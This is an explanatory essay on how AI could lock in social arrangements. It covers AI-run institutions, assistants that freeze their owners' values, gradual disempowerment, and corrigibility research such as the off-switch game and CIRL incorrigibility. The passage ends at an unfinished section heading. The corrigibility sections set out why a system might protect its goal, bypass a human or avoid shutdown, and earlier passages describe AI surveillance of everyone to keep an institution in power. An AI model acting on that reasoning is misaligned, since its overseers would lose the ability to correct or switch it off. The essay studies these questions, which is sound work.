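*AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. An institution run by AI systems should have much better odds. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled, and ordinary pandemics wouldn't affect them.

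People could be a greater threat, but a dominant institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that in 2022, renting computing power comparable to a human brain, or possibly greater, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after two decades, or a fifth of world output in 2022. The argument therefore depends on computing continuing to get cheaper. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to speed this up and to make the world much richer.

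They also think the institution would not need to watch everyone. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it, gaining comparable power, or escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage if power were highly centralised.

Censorship would matter less to the institution than it does to human dictators, because the institution wouldn't depend on the population's support. Residents might be free to publish whatever they liked about the regime, but it would have no reason to respond. The founders could, however, design an institution that prevented any coup or revolution and still carried out the result of every vote.

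*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It might be nearly invisible if it only maintained certain background conditions and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable" once it had formed.

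A bad singleton would also escape the pressures that help correct a bad state. When a state stagnates, other states may overtake it, invade it or pass on their inventions, and its people may emigrate or copy a neighbour's reforms. On a smaller scale, a resident of the city who is tired of refused permits can move to the next town, and if street assemblies work well there, her old neighbours will probably hear about it. If the same AI system ran every town, she couldn't get away from it by moving, and there would be no better example to point to. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies for this reason.

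### What has brought down governments before

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that four past causes of instability might each matter much less in the future. If so, the fact that no government has lasted anywhere near a million years is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a fixed goal could be enforced for that long.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious cause of a regime's end. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies defeated it. Foreign influence can also be subtler. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face no foreign influence, but AI doesn't by itself create a world government, so ruling out this cause depends largely on assuming unchallenged power. Finnveden and his co-authors claim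 only that a world government could be established if enough of the world wanted one.

Ageing and succession are easier to remove, because AI systems don't grow old. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, which suggests that most dictators lose power in other ways. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime would have no succession crisis and probably no coup, though Hanson would point out that individuals also change their values during their lives.

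New technology can shift power between groups and spread new ideas. Agriculture, for example, favoured larger and more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if society invented everything worth inventing, or sooner if a dominant institution became too powerful for any invention to threaten.

Before that, however, AI would probably make this cause of instability much worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. In the paper's illustration, the years from 1925 to 2025 are compressed into ten, so about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Any institution trying to keep a social arrangement fixed would first have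 to survive this period. Finnveden et al. expect this turmoil to encourage leaders to invest in stability, since they might need it just to stay alive and in office.

The last cause is rebellion from within. Most plotters need the army or the security forces to join them or at least stand aside, and AI forces aligned with the institution's goal would do neither. This is probably the largest change AI would make to politics, and it could affect even a small institution. Human police officers can refuse to clear a square full of their neighbours. If the city replaced them with robots that followed the public-order index, residents would lose that protection long before anyone set up a world government. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the robots would be reliably aligned with the index.

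Finnveden and his co-authors say that their list may be incomplete. They aim only to show that past instability isn't strong evidence that stability will be impossible, and they succeed. No past government had AGI, so history provides little evidence about one that does. But for the same reason, there is no historical example of AI making a government stable.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops with the ball in one slot. A post on the blog Crooked Timber, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), describes his earlier claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. The roulette comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the ball stops due to friction, and people disagree about whether advanced technology would have a similar effect on society.

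### Millions of years, and trillions

Finnveden and his co-authors consider their claims about storing goals and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems can be aligned and kept from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they can't rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because this would be compatible with complete stagnation. If nobody invents anything and the economy doesn't grow, AI systems have little to learn, and little would cause their values to change. A goal like the city's would also favour a society that has almost stopped changing. They think it would be "quite easy" to avoid value changes if a civilisation was willing to accept stagnation. But a civilisation rarely agrees on anything, so their confidence also depends on the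 institution having enough power to stop the people who weren't willing.

Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the sun changes, so an institution enforcing a fixed goal would have to spread into space to last longer. If it had halted technological progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth. The institution might also meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. Physicists' predictions about the next trillion years could also be wrong.

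Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Overall, they think there is at least a 20% chance that this is feasible. These are personal estimates, not derived from a model. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here." He may be right, but a billion years would still cover the lives of every resident of the city and all their foreseeable descendants.

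### Would anyone build such an institution?

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a short argument that societies will eventually stabilise. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and no way out of it, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. But the argument can fail if the yearly chance keeps falling. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the probability would never rise above about 18%.

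Some people would certainly be tempted to lock in a social arrangement. Past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, and almost any group with views about the future has some reason to protect those views. Finnveden and his co-authors think getting powerful groups to agree would be a larger obstacle than the economic cost. They speculate that AI could help, because rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them trusted the others to keep.

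MacAskill goes further, arguing that some lasting effects are reasonably likely. In his central example, a country or coalition that dominates the world trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it control of the police and the army, and reloads the AGI's original version to check later ones. He compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. He also thinks that two rival countries could make a permanent treaty if they could verify that all their military and police AI systems were loyal to it. Verifying that would require understanding what goes on inside AI systems far better than anyone does today.

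He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than 1 in 3 chance that AI will begin to accelerate its own progress dramatically within ten years. Both numbers are his own judgement.

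The founders could also build up to permanent stability in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses that time to make itself very likely to last another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Reaching a million years would take 17 such stages. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have only a 17% chance of completing them all. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved with each stage, the chance of completing them all would be 81%. To be likely to last that long, the government would therefore have to get better at holding power as it went.

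Hanson doubts that any single power would get into this position. He argues that immortality doesn't lead to domination, and gives the example of bacteria, which compete fiercely and which biologists until recently thought were immortal. The only scenario he finds in MacAskill's book that could produce a takeover is a single AI system very quickly becoming far more capable than everyone else, and he is sceptical of that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't answer this objection directly, because they assume dominance from the start.

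MacAskill gives two replies in his later essay. The first is that during very rapid AI progress, a country or alliance could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. The second is that several powers could each keep their own arrangement if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Easier defence would also help answer an objection that a reader posted under his summary, that immortal AI institutions with conflicting values would fight and natural selection would then decide which values survived. But as MacAskill acknowledges, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody found a way past them. Nobody knows whether future weapons will favour attack or defence.

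Hanson is more worried about the people trying to prevent lock-in. MacAskill's book recommends limits on competition between countries and a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choices. Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to enforce this could itself fix values in place, probably faster than competition would. The same could happen on a smaller scale if a national regulator made every city use the same approved AI system so that no city could lock in its own arrangement. A resident who disliked the result would then find the same rules in the next city.

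## Lock-in through many assistants that hold people to past values

A society could also stop changing even if no single institution dominates it. Suppose the city council switches off its AI system without replacing it, but by then every resident has a personal AI assistant. The assistants sort the news, draft letters to the council, suggest how to vote in local ballots and turn down invitations their owners would probably dislike. To do this, each assistant keeps a record of what its owner values.

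One resident got her assistant in a year when street assemblies annoyed her. They bother her a little less now, but the assistant still puts stories about noise at the top of her news and declines her neighbours' invitations, so she has few chances to warm to the assemblies further. If the same thing happens in a hundred thousand households, the city could keep its old customs even though nobody has refused a permit for an assembly and no system has a goal for the city as a whole.

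This kind of lock-in would result from static alignment, which means fitting an AI system to people's values as recorded at one time, with slow or no updating. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, points out that the usual training methods work this way. Developers collect people's judgements, train a model on them and release it, and the model doesn't follow later changes in those judgements unless somebody collects more. A personal assistant with a memory can update its record, so lock-in would depend on how quickly it does so and how much it influences its owner.

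### A person, a record and a changing society

Tomašev and colleagues describe each person with three quantities. V stands for the values the person holds now, and M for the assistant's record of them. E, the environment, stands for the values that would serve the person best under current conditions, which change as technology, the economy and the population change. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the model moves V and M at every step as follows:

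change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The person learns from experience at rate w, which pulls her values towards E. The assistant pulls her values towards its record of them with strength α, and updates that record at rate λ.

Now let the environment move at a steady speed v. After a while everything moves at that speed, but some way behind. The record can only keep up if λ(V − M) equals v, so it trails the person by v/λ. Putting that into the first equation gives the distance by which the person trails the environment:

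lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v.

The table uses the paper's default settings of w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and v = 0.002. The last column comes from solving the same equations for one person after a sudden change in the environment, discussed below.

| Alignment strength α | Steady lag | Lag in steps | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 287 |

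A step has no fixed length in the model. If it is a week, people with the strongest assistants in the table are a little over two years behind, and if it is a month, they are ten years behind. In both cases they change as fast as everybody else, so the lag stays steady and the city still accepts street assemblies, but later than it otherwise would have.

In the model, "alignment strength" (α) measures how strongly an assistant's conversation draws people towards its record of them. According to a footnote in the paper, it can be thought of as a type of AI influence. It does not measure how well an assistant serves its owner. An assistant could carry out every request perfectly and still have an α of zero, so the table does not show that better assistants do more harm.

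Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap" that might keep people from noticing the lag. The distance d between a person and her record is v/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, and α doesn't affect it. In the model, the chance that she uses the assistant depends only on d and equals exp(−5d²), which here is 99.8%. Because the record matches her so closely, she keeps trusting the assistant even when both are far behind the times.

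### Records that nobody updates

If λ is zero, the assistant never updates its record, and the formula for the steady lag no longer works because it divides by zero. The result for this case is simple arithmetic on the paper's equations. With M fixed at its starting point, the person's values end up moving at a speed of

w/(α + w) × v.

At α = 0.1 this is 0.05/0.15, so her values move at one third of the speed of change. At every step the gap grows by the remaining two thirds of the change, without limit. After 1,000 steps it is about 1.34, compared with 0.08 for someone whose assistant keeps its record up to date.

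This seemingly strong argument that frozen assistants would lock in old values relies on people listening to an assistant they have come to disagree with. After those 1,000 steps, the person's values are about 0.66 away from the record, and by the model's own formula, she has only an 11% chance of using the assistant. The equation for V leaves this out, because Tomašev and colleagues hold usage constant when they calculate the assistant's influence. If that influence weakened as usage fell, the gap would reach about 0.4 after some 400 steps and then shrink back towards 0.04 as she lost interest in the assistant.

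A frozen assistant that seemed to agree with its owner could hold her back for much longer than one that openly repeated her old opinions. The paper adds a sycophancy index s, which reduces the disagreement that people perceive by multiplying d² by (1 − s). With s = 0.9, the largest gap in the same calculation would be about 1.25 instead of 0.4.

Developers train assistants on documents that set out how they should behave, so assistants also share an influence that no owner chose. The paper models such a document as a fixed point that pulls on every record. Suppose this pull is as strong as the updating rate, α is 0.1, and the city has two groups with no contact, whose circumstances favour values of +1 and −1. If the document sits at 0, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. If society also keeps moving and nobody revises the document, people's values move half as fast as society in the equations.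 People could again lose interest in their assistants, but switching to another company's assistant wouldn't help much if every company had a similar document. Developers do revise these documents, and Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026.

### Sudden changes

To study abrupt changes, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with assistants, using 60 numbers to describe each person's values. They moved the environment by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until people's average utility, a measure of how well their values fitted the environment, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, meaning that an assistant pulls hard towards a record it rarely updates.

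A smaller experiment used a more extreme shock of 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. People with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants, and the paper describes them as trapped. The run probably ended before they had time to recover, since the paper also proves that the effects of any shock die away as long as all the rates are above zero. The arithmetic behind the table implies that 37% of the gap would remain at the end of the run with α = 0.5, and 6% with α = 0.1.

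### Institutions that follow opinion

So far the environment has moved at its own speed, whatever people thought. In real societies, people's values also shape laws and institutions. An extended version of the model includes this through κ, the rate at which institutions move towards the average person's values. The speed of change then becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w) × (1 + α/λ)).

With an illustrative κ of 0.05, society changes at half its original speed with no assistants, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. The assistants slow people down, the council slows too because it follows its voters, and the slower institutions then give people less to catch up with. This is closer to a static society than the steady lag is, because change itself slows down.

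The model also oddly implies that a council that ignored its residents would keep society moving at full speed. This is because all progress in the model comes from outside pressures such as new technology, and people can only follow or hold things back. Nobody in it campaigns for a change before conditions demand it. The model also treats social influence as averaging, so talking to friends can't help the average person catch up when everyone faces the same environment. Averaging can't represent how real reform movements often begin, with a small group persuading a larger one.

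The model also assumes that E is the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society were gradually abandoning protections for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values would help them. The model also keeps the same people in the population throughout, so Tomašev and colleagues regard its results as reasonable only within a generation. This is a serious limit for an argument about lock-in, because a child who gets her first assistant in 2060 has no record from 2030 to hold her back, though her parents' views and a developer's old document might still do so.

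### Counting the same belief twice

People could also get stuck as a group, by all learning from one AI model that learns from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of this in which the group remains confident in a false belief.

Suppose 100 residents want to know how often street assemblies end in a fight. Each watches a few assemblies and makes an estimate. A model combines the estimates and tells everyone the result. Each resident treats this result as new evidence, although it already includes her estimate, and becomes more confident. The model then collects her more confident estimate and counts the same few assemblies again.

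Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's. (These are degrees of trust and have nothing to do with the updating rate λ.) A weight of 1 means treating a stated belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. In a group of N, made up of the model and N − 1 people, each unit of confidence that people report to the model comes back to them as

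(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units. If this product is 0.5, the repeats add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, and the original evidence never gets more than twice its proper weight. If the product is 2, the weight of the original evidence doubles with every round trip. New observations arrive at a steady rate and soon count for almost nothing.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if the product is 1 or less and does not if it is above 1. With 100 people and one model, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1. They checked this with 15 simulated runs at each of three values of the product. At 0.9 the groups approached the truth, at 1.0 they approached it but were overconfident, and at 1.1 every group settled on a false value.

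A belief counts as "false" here if it differs from the truth at all. If 100 residents make independent observations, the average of their first estimates will usually be off by only about a tenth of one person's typical error. The excessive confidence is a bigger problem for a society that changes. The truth never changes in the paper's model, but if assemblies became peaceful after ten years, a group above the threshold would hardly notice, because its earliest observations would outweigh everything it saw later.

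The proof assumes people don't realise that the model's answer contains their own views, since anyone who did could discount it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows, so a model with millions of users isn't automatically above the threshold.

### Simulated believers and real chats

To see whether something similar would happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarized all their opinions. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority.

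Another model scored each opinion between 0 and 1. On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps with an average score near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Across eight runs, the agents ended up close together near one end of the scale on every topic.

Language models may be poor substitutes for people in this kind of simulation. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and then reconsidered their views. The models changed their opinions more often than the participants but by smaller amounts, took neutral positions too often, and couldn't tell which comments people would find convincing. They did better when the researchers gave them each participant's real starting opinion. The simulation by Qiu and colleagues began with real opinions, but from the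 second round on, the agents revised opinions a model had written. A tendency to make frequent small changes could matter a great deal over 200 rounds, but a preference for neutral positions doesn't explain why the agents ended up at the extremes.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the feedback loop among real users. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a site that gave access to the chatbot. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity shows how much of the tree typically lies between two randomly chosen concepts, and they applied it mostly to concepts about morality, politics or religion.

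Qiu and colleagues first asked whether diversity fell over time. For these value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have used the cheaper model for different tasks, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference between the models on value-laden concepts.

They also tested whether the trend bent downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one. This is a better test of the loop, because other influences on users usually change smoothly. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three changes they could test. But the evidence for the last change to GPT-3.5-turbo was mixed, with a significant fall on only two of six measures and a slight rise on another.

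Different people might have been using the site after each change, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). The measures also overlap a good deal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

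Confounding is the main difficulty with this evidence. A new version may write in a different style or be better at certain tasks, and either could change what people ask about without any feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People can also ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions. And the conversations all date from before 2025, so they involve much older models and aren't evidence of what happens when an assistant keeps a detailed record of its owner for years.

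A randomised trial would be much more informative, and Qiu and colleagues suggest running one with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole loop with human participants.

### Do assistants hold people back?

Experiments cited by Tomašev and colleagues have tested half of the loop, AI's influence on people. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. In a third, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

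These results are strong evidence that assistants can influence people. But the DeepMind model depends on influence towards a person's own earlier values, which none of these experiments tested for. The conspiracy experiment in fact moved people away from long-held beliefs. No value of α in the table comes from measurements of real assistants.

Sycophancy is probably the closest thing to this pull that researchers have observed. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on people's approval produces it because people reward agreement more reliably than correction. They cite research showing that repetition makes false statements feel truer, and conclude that an assistant that echoes a misconception helps entrench it. They propose holding every assistant to fixed standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever its users prefer. This would help with factual questions,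 such as how often assemblies end in a fight, but less with whether the street should belong to cars or to neighbours, where Kazeev and Phan want assistants to accommodate a wide range of values.

Assistants could also broaden people's views. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise in diversity among some users may reflect people learning to use a versatile tool, and they mention fact-checking as another force against lock-in. Suppose, in the DeepMind equations, that an assistant has an α of 0.1 but also doubles the rate at which its owner learns about the world, from 0.05 to 0.1. The owner's lag is then 0.04, the same as with no assistant.

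The opposite could happen if people learned about the world mainly through their assistants. In another of the paper's extensions, the assistant mixes its record into what its owner sees. If half of what she sees comes from the record, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. So the resident with the old dislike of street assemblies might be served well by an assistant that occasionally reported on a good one, but badly by one that only passed on complaints. Measuring what assistants show their owners would be easier than measuring α, and it might settle more of the disagreement.

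### Institutions that stop needing people

Residents could in principle stop using assistants that held their society back. Hila (2026) uses game theory in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* to explain why they might not. As an invented example, suppose that checking an assistant's advice takes a resident 3 units of effort. Checking brings her 1 unit of benefit and brings 0.05 units to each of 99 neighbours, who benefit from living among well-informed people. If everybody checks, each person gains 2.95 units overall. But each resident is 2 units better off not checking, whatever the others do, so nobody checks. Hila calls the result sociotechnical lock-in and argues that shared norms and institutional rules could prevent it. The argument is theoretical and concerns declining standards of knowledge, but the same reasoning could apply to decisions that people hand over permanently.

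Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, without any AI system seizing power. They say that governments, economies and cultures serve people both because people direct them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and obey the law. This dependence may do more than elections to keep the systems serving people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

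The city council, for example, has always had to care whether residents moved away, because it would lose their taxes and its bus drivers. Now AI systems drive the buses, and taxes on AI companies pay for nearly everything. Residents can still vote, but the council loses very little by disappointing them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

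Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the council gave every resident an income from its AI taxes, nobody would go hungry, but residents would depend on a council that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from automation could also use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues support these claims with economic reasoning and historical comparisons but don't test them in a model or an experiment.

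Assistants may be an early stage in this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. If those teams do better work but their output reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from human values while people still do part of it.

It is less clear that any of this would produce a static society. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe drift, and they expect AI to make culture change faster, possibly too fast for people to follow. One could infer a static version from their argument, in which automated institutions might keep pursuing the objectives they had when people still mattered to them, because nobody left has the leverage to revise them. They come closest to this when they warn that such systems may keep functioning "as requested locally"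 while society as a whole stops serving people. In the city, software would still enforce the permit rules, and the council would have no reason to reconsider them.

Competition makes this inference doubtful. In their account, institutions adopt AI because those that refuse fall behind, and a city that ran on forty-year-old objectives could fall behind in the same way. An old arrangement would be most likely to survive where keeping it did not put the city at a disadvantage, as with a ban on street assemblies. The exclusion of people from decisions could last much longer. It would count as lock-in under the definition used earlier, because who directs society would have become predictable, even if everything else kept changing.

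Kulveit and colleagues give a small real example of a pattern that persisted without anyone trying to preserve it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally threatening character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and developers trained later models on text that included those reports. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But developers noticed, and most now adjust their public models to prevent this.

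*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. The residents have lost their influence once the council can ignore them, but their disempowerment isn't permanent if they can still elect a council that takes back control of the permits.

The process also requires AI to keep improving until institutions need almost no people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming this progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled when AI systems could drive the city's buses but not repair them, the mechanics could still go on strike.

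## Keeping AI systems correctable

The argument for lock-in fails if the city council can change its AI system or switch it off. The standard term for a system that allows this is "corrigible", which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in *Corrigibility* (2015). They define a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it repairs it or at least tells them. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

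A shutdown button that works on the day a council hands control to an AI system is only a small part of keeping that system correctable. The difficulties begin when the system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or persuading the council not to press it. Most research on this problem is mathematics about hypothetical agents, so it can show what a system would have a reason to do, but not what any particular system will do.

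### Why a system would protect its goal

Suppose the council wants to lower the public-order target from 90 to 80. The system evaluates the change by its current goal. With a target of 80, it would let the index settle at, say, 85, which would fail the current goal every month. Using the reward and discount factor from earlier, keeping the current goal is worth 100 and accepting the new one is worth 0. The council may have excellent reasons for the change, but the calculation doesn't include them. Soares and colleagues point out that the system would still use its current goal even if it knew its programmers had meant to give it a different one.

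In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification unless designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because an agent can act for this reason without having an urge to, just as most people fill in tax returns to keep out of trouble.

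Bostrom also thinks keeping the goal may matter more than survival for software. A system that can copy itself needn't protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal continues. If a council switched off one server but left the same instruction running on another, it would have corrected little.

The argument applies only to final goals, so the system will stop rerouting buses once rerouting them no longer helps the index. Bostrom adds that an agent might change even a final goal to make itself trustworthy in a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. For example, the city's system might accept a target of 88 if the council would otherwise scrap it.

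A maintenance goal makes the problem last longer. Once a system has met an achievement goal, the council can change it freely. A system with an open-ended goal to stay at 90 stands to lose the same 100 in reward whether the council changes it in the first month, after ten years or after a century. An expiry date helps here too. By the final month the system has only one month's reward left to lose, so the council could wait until then to change it.

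### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving the system a different goal, which is to pursue whatever the human values while being unsure what that is. A human who tries to switch the system off then gives it useful information about those values.

In their game, the system can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. Suppose the city's system is considering an end to street assemblies. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that residents would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that they would hate it, which is worth −20. Its options are worth

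acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for an informed human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The system defers because her decision improves the result by its own standard, not because it is rewarded for obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the system is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

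If the system is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the human also makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the system has a reason to bypass her. The table shows how much the system gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, as its confidence rises.

| Confidence that the action is good | Gain if the human never errs | Gain if the human errs 10% of the time |
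|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 1 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 |

With the fallible human, the incentive reverses just below 95%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human signals her preferences to the robot. When she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

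Bypassing a human isn't always wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a system that was certain of its own judgment could come to bypass competent adults in the same way, even a whole city council.

Designers also can't just make the system as unsure as possible about its goal, because it would then do little good. The loss is greater when the system has more actions to choose from. A city system that asked the council about every bus would be very safe, but it would save so little work that the council would soon go back to using clerks.

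### When uncertainty runs out

A system that learns will normally become less uncertain. Suppose each quiet year doubles the system's estimate of the odds that residents would be glad to see the assemblies go. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 and reach 12 to 1 after three years and 24 to 1 after four. In the table's last column the incentive reverses at 18 to 1, so from the fourth year the system has a reason to stop asking. After ten years the odds are 1,536 to 1. If residents then changed their minds, and each later year halved the odds, the system would have no reason to ask again until seven years later.

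This happens because the system assumes that residents' preferences never change. If it instead allowed for a 10% chance each year that residents had changed their minds, its confidence would level off at about 90%, and asking them would remain worthwhile. For a system meant to run for decades, allowing for such changes may matter more than how uncertain it is on the first day.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit. In their game, the human's decision is the system's only source of information. If the system could learn from elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good and then decide for itself.

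The system can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a system whose programmers have made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In the paper's game, one action gains 2 or loses 50, depending on something only the human knows, while a safe action gains 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the code makes the system treat the possible loss as a gain. The faulty system is still uncertain, but the risky action looks better than the safe one in every possibility it considers, so it ignores the human's advice. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and the action harmful, which adds an average loss of 2.5 per game. The most anyone can gain is 2, so playing the game loses on average.

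Giving the human a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to follow it. Carey then hard-codes obedience to that instruction. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does something else, which yields a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. But if the system can avoid the state in which the instruction works, it does, and the game becomes a losing one again.

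The city's system needs to allow for the possibility that residents value street assemblies. If its designers make it uncertain only about how much residents dislike them, no protest, petition or vote will lead it to conclude that residents value them. Soares and colleagues had raised the same objection using the example of a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Such a system might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and investigate this carefully, while resisting every attempt to stop it from drugging people.

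Carey argues that when a system defers to people because it is uncertain about its goal, its deference depends on engineers getting both the whole set of possible goals and the way the system learns about them right. He would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small module that engineers can check, because an off switch is needed mainly when something else has gone wrong.

### Paying a system to accept shutdown

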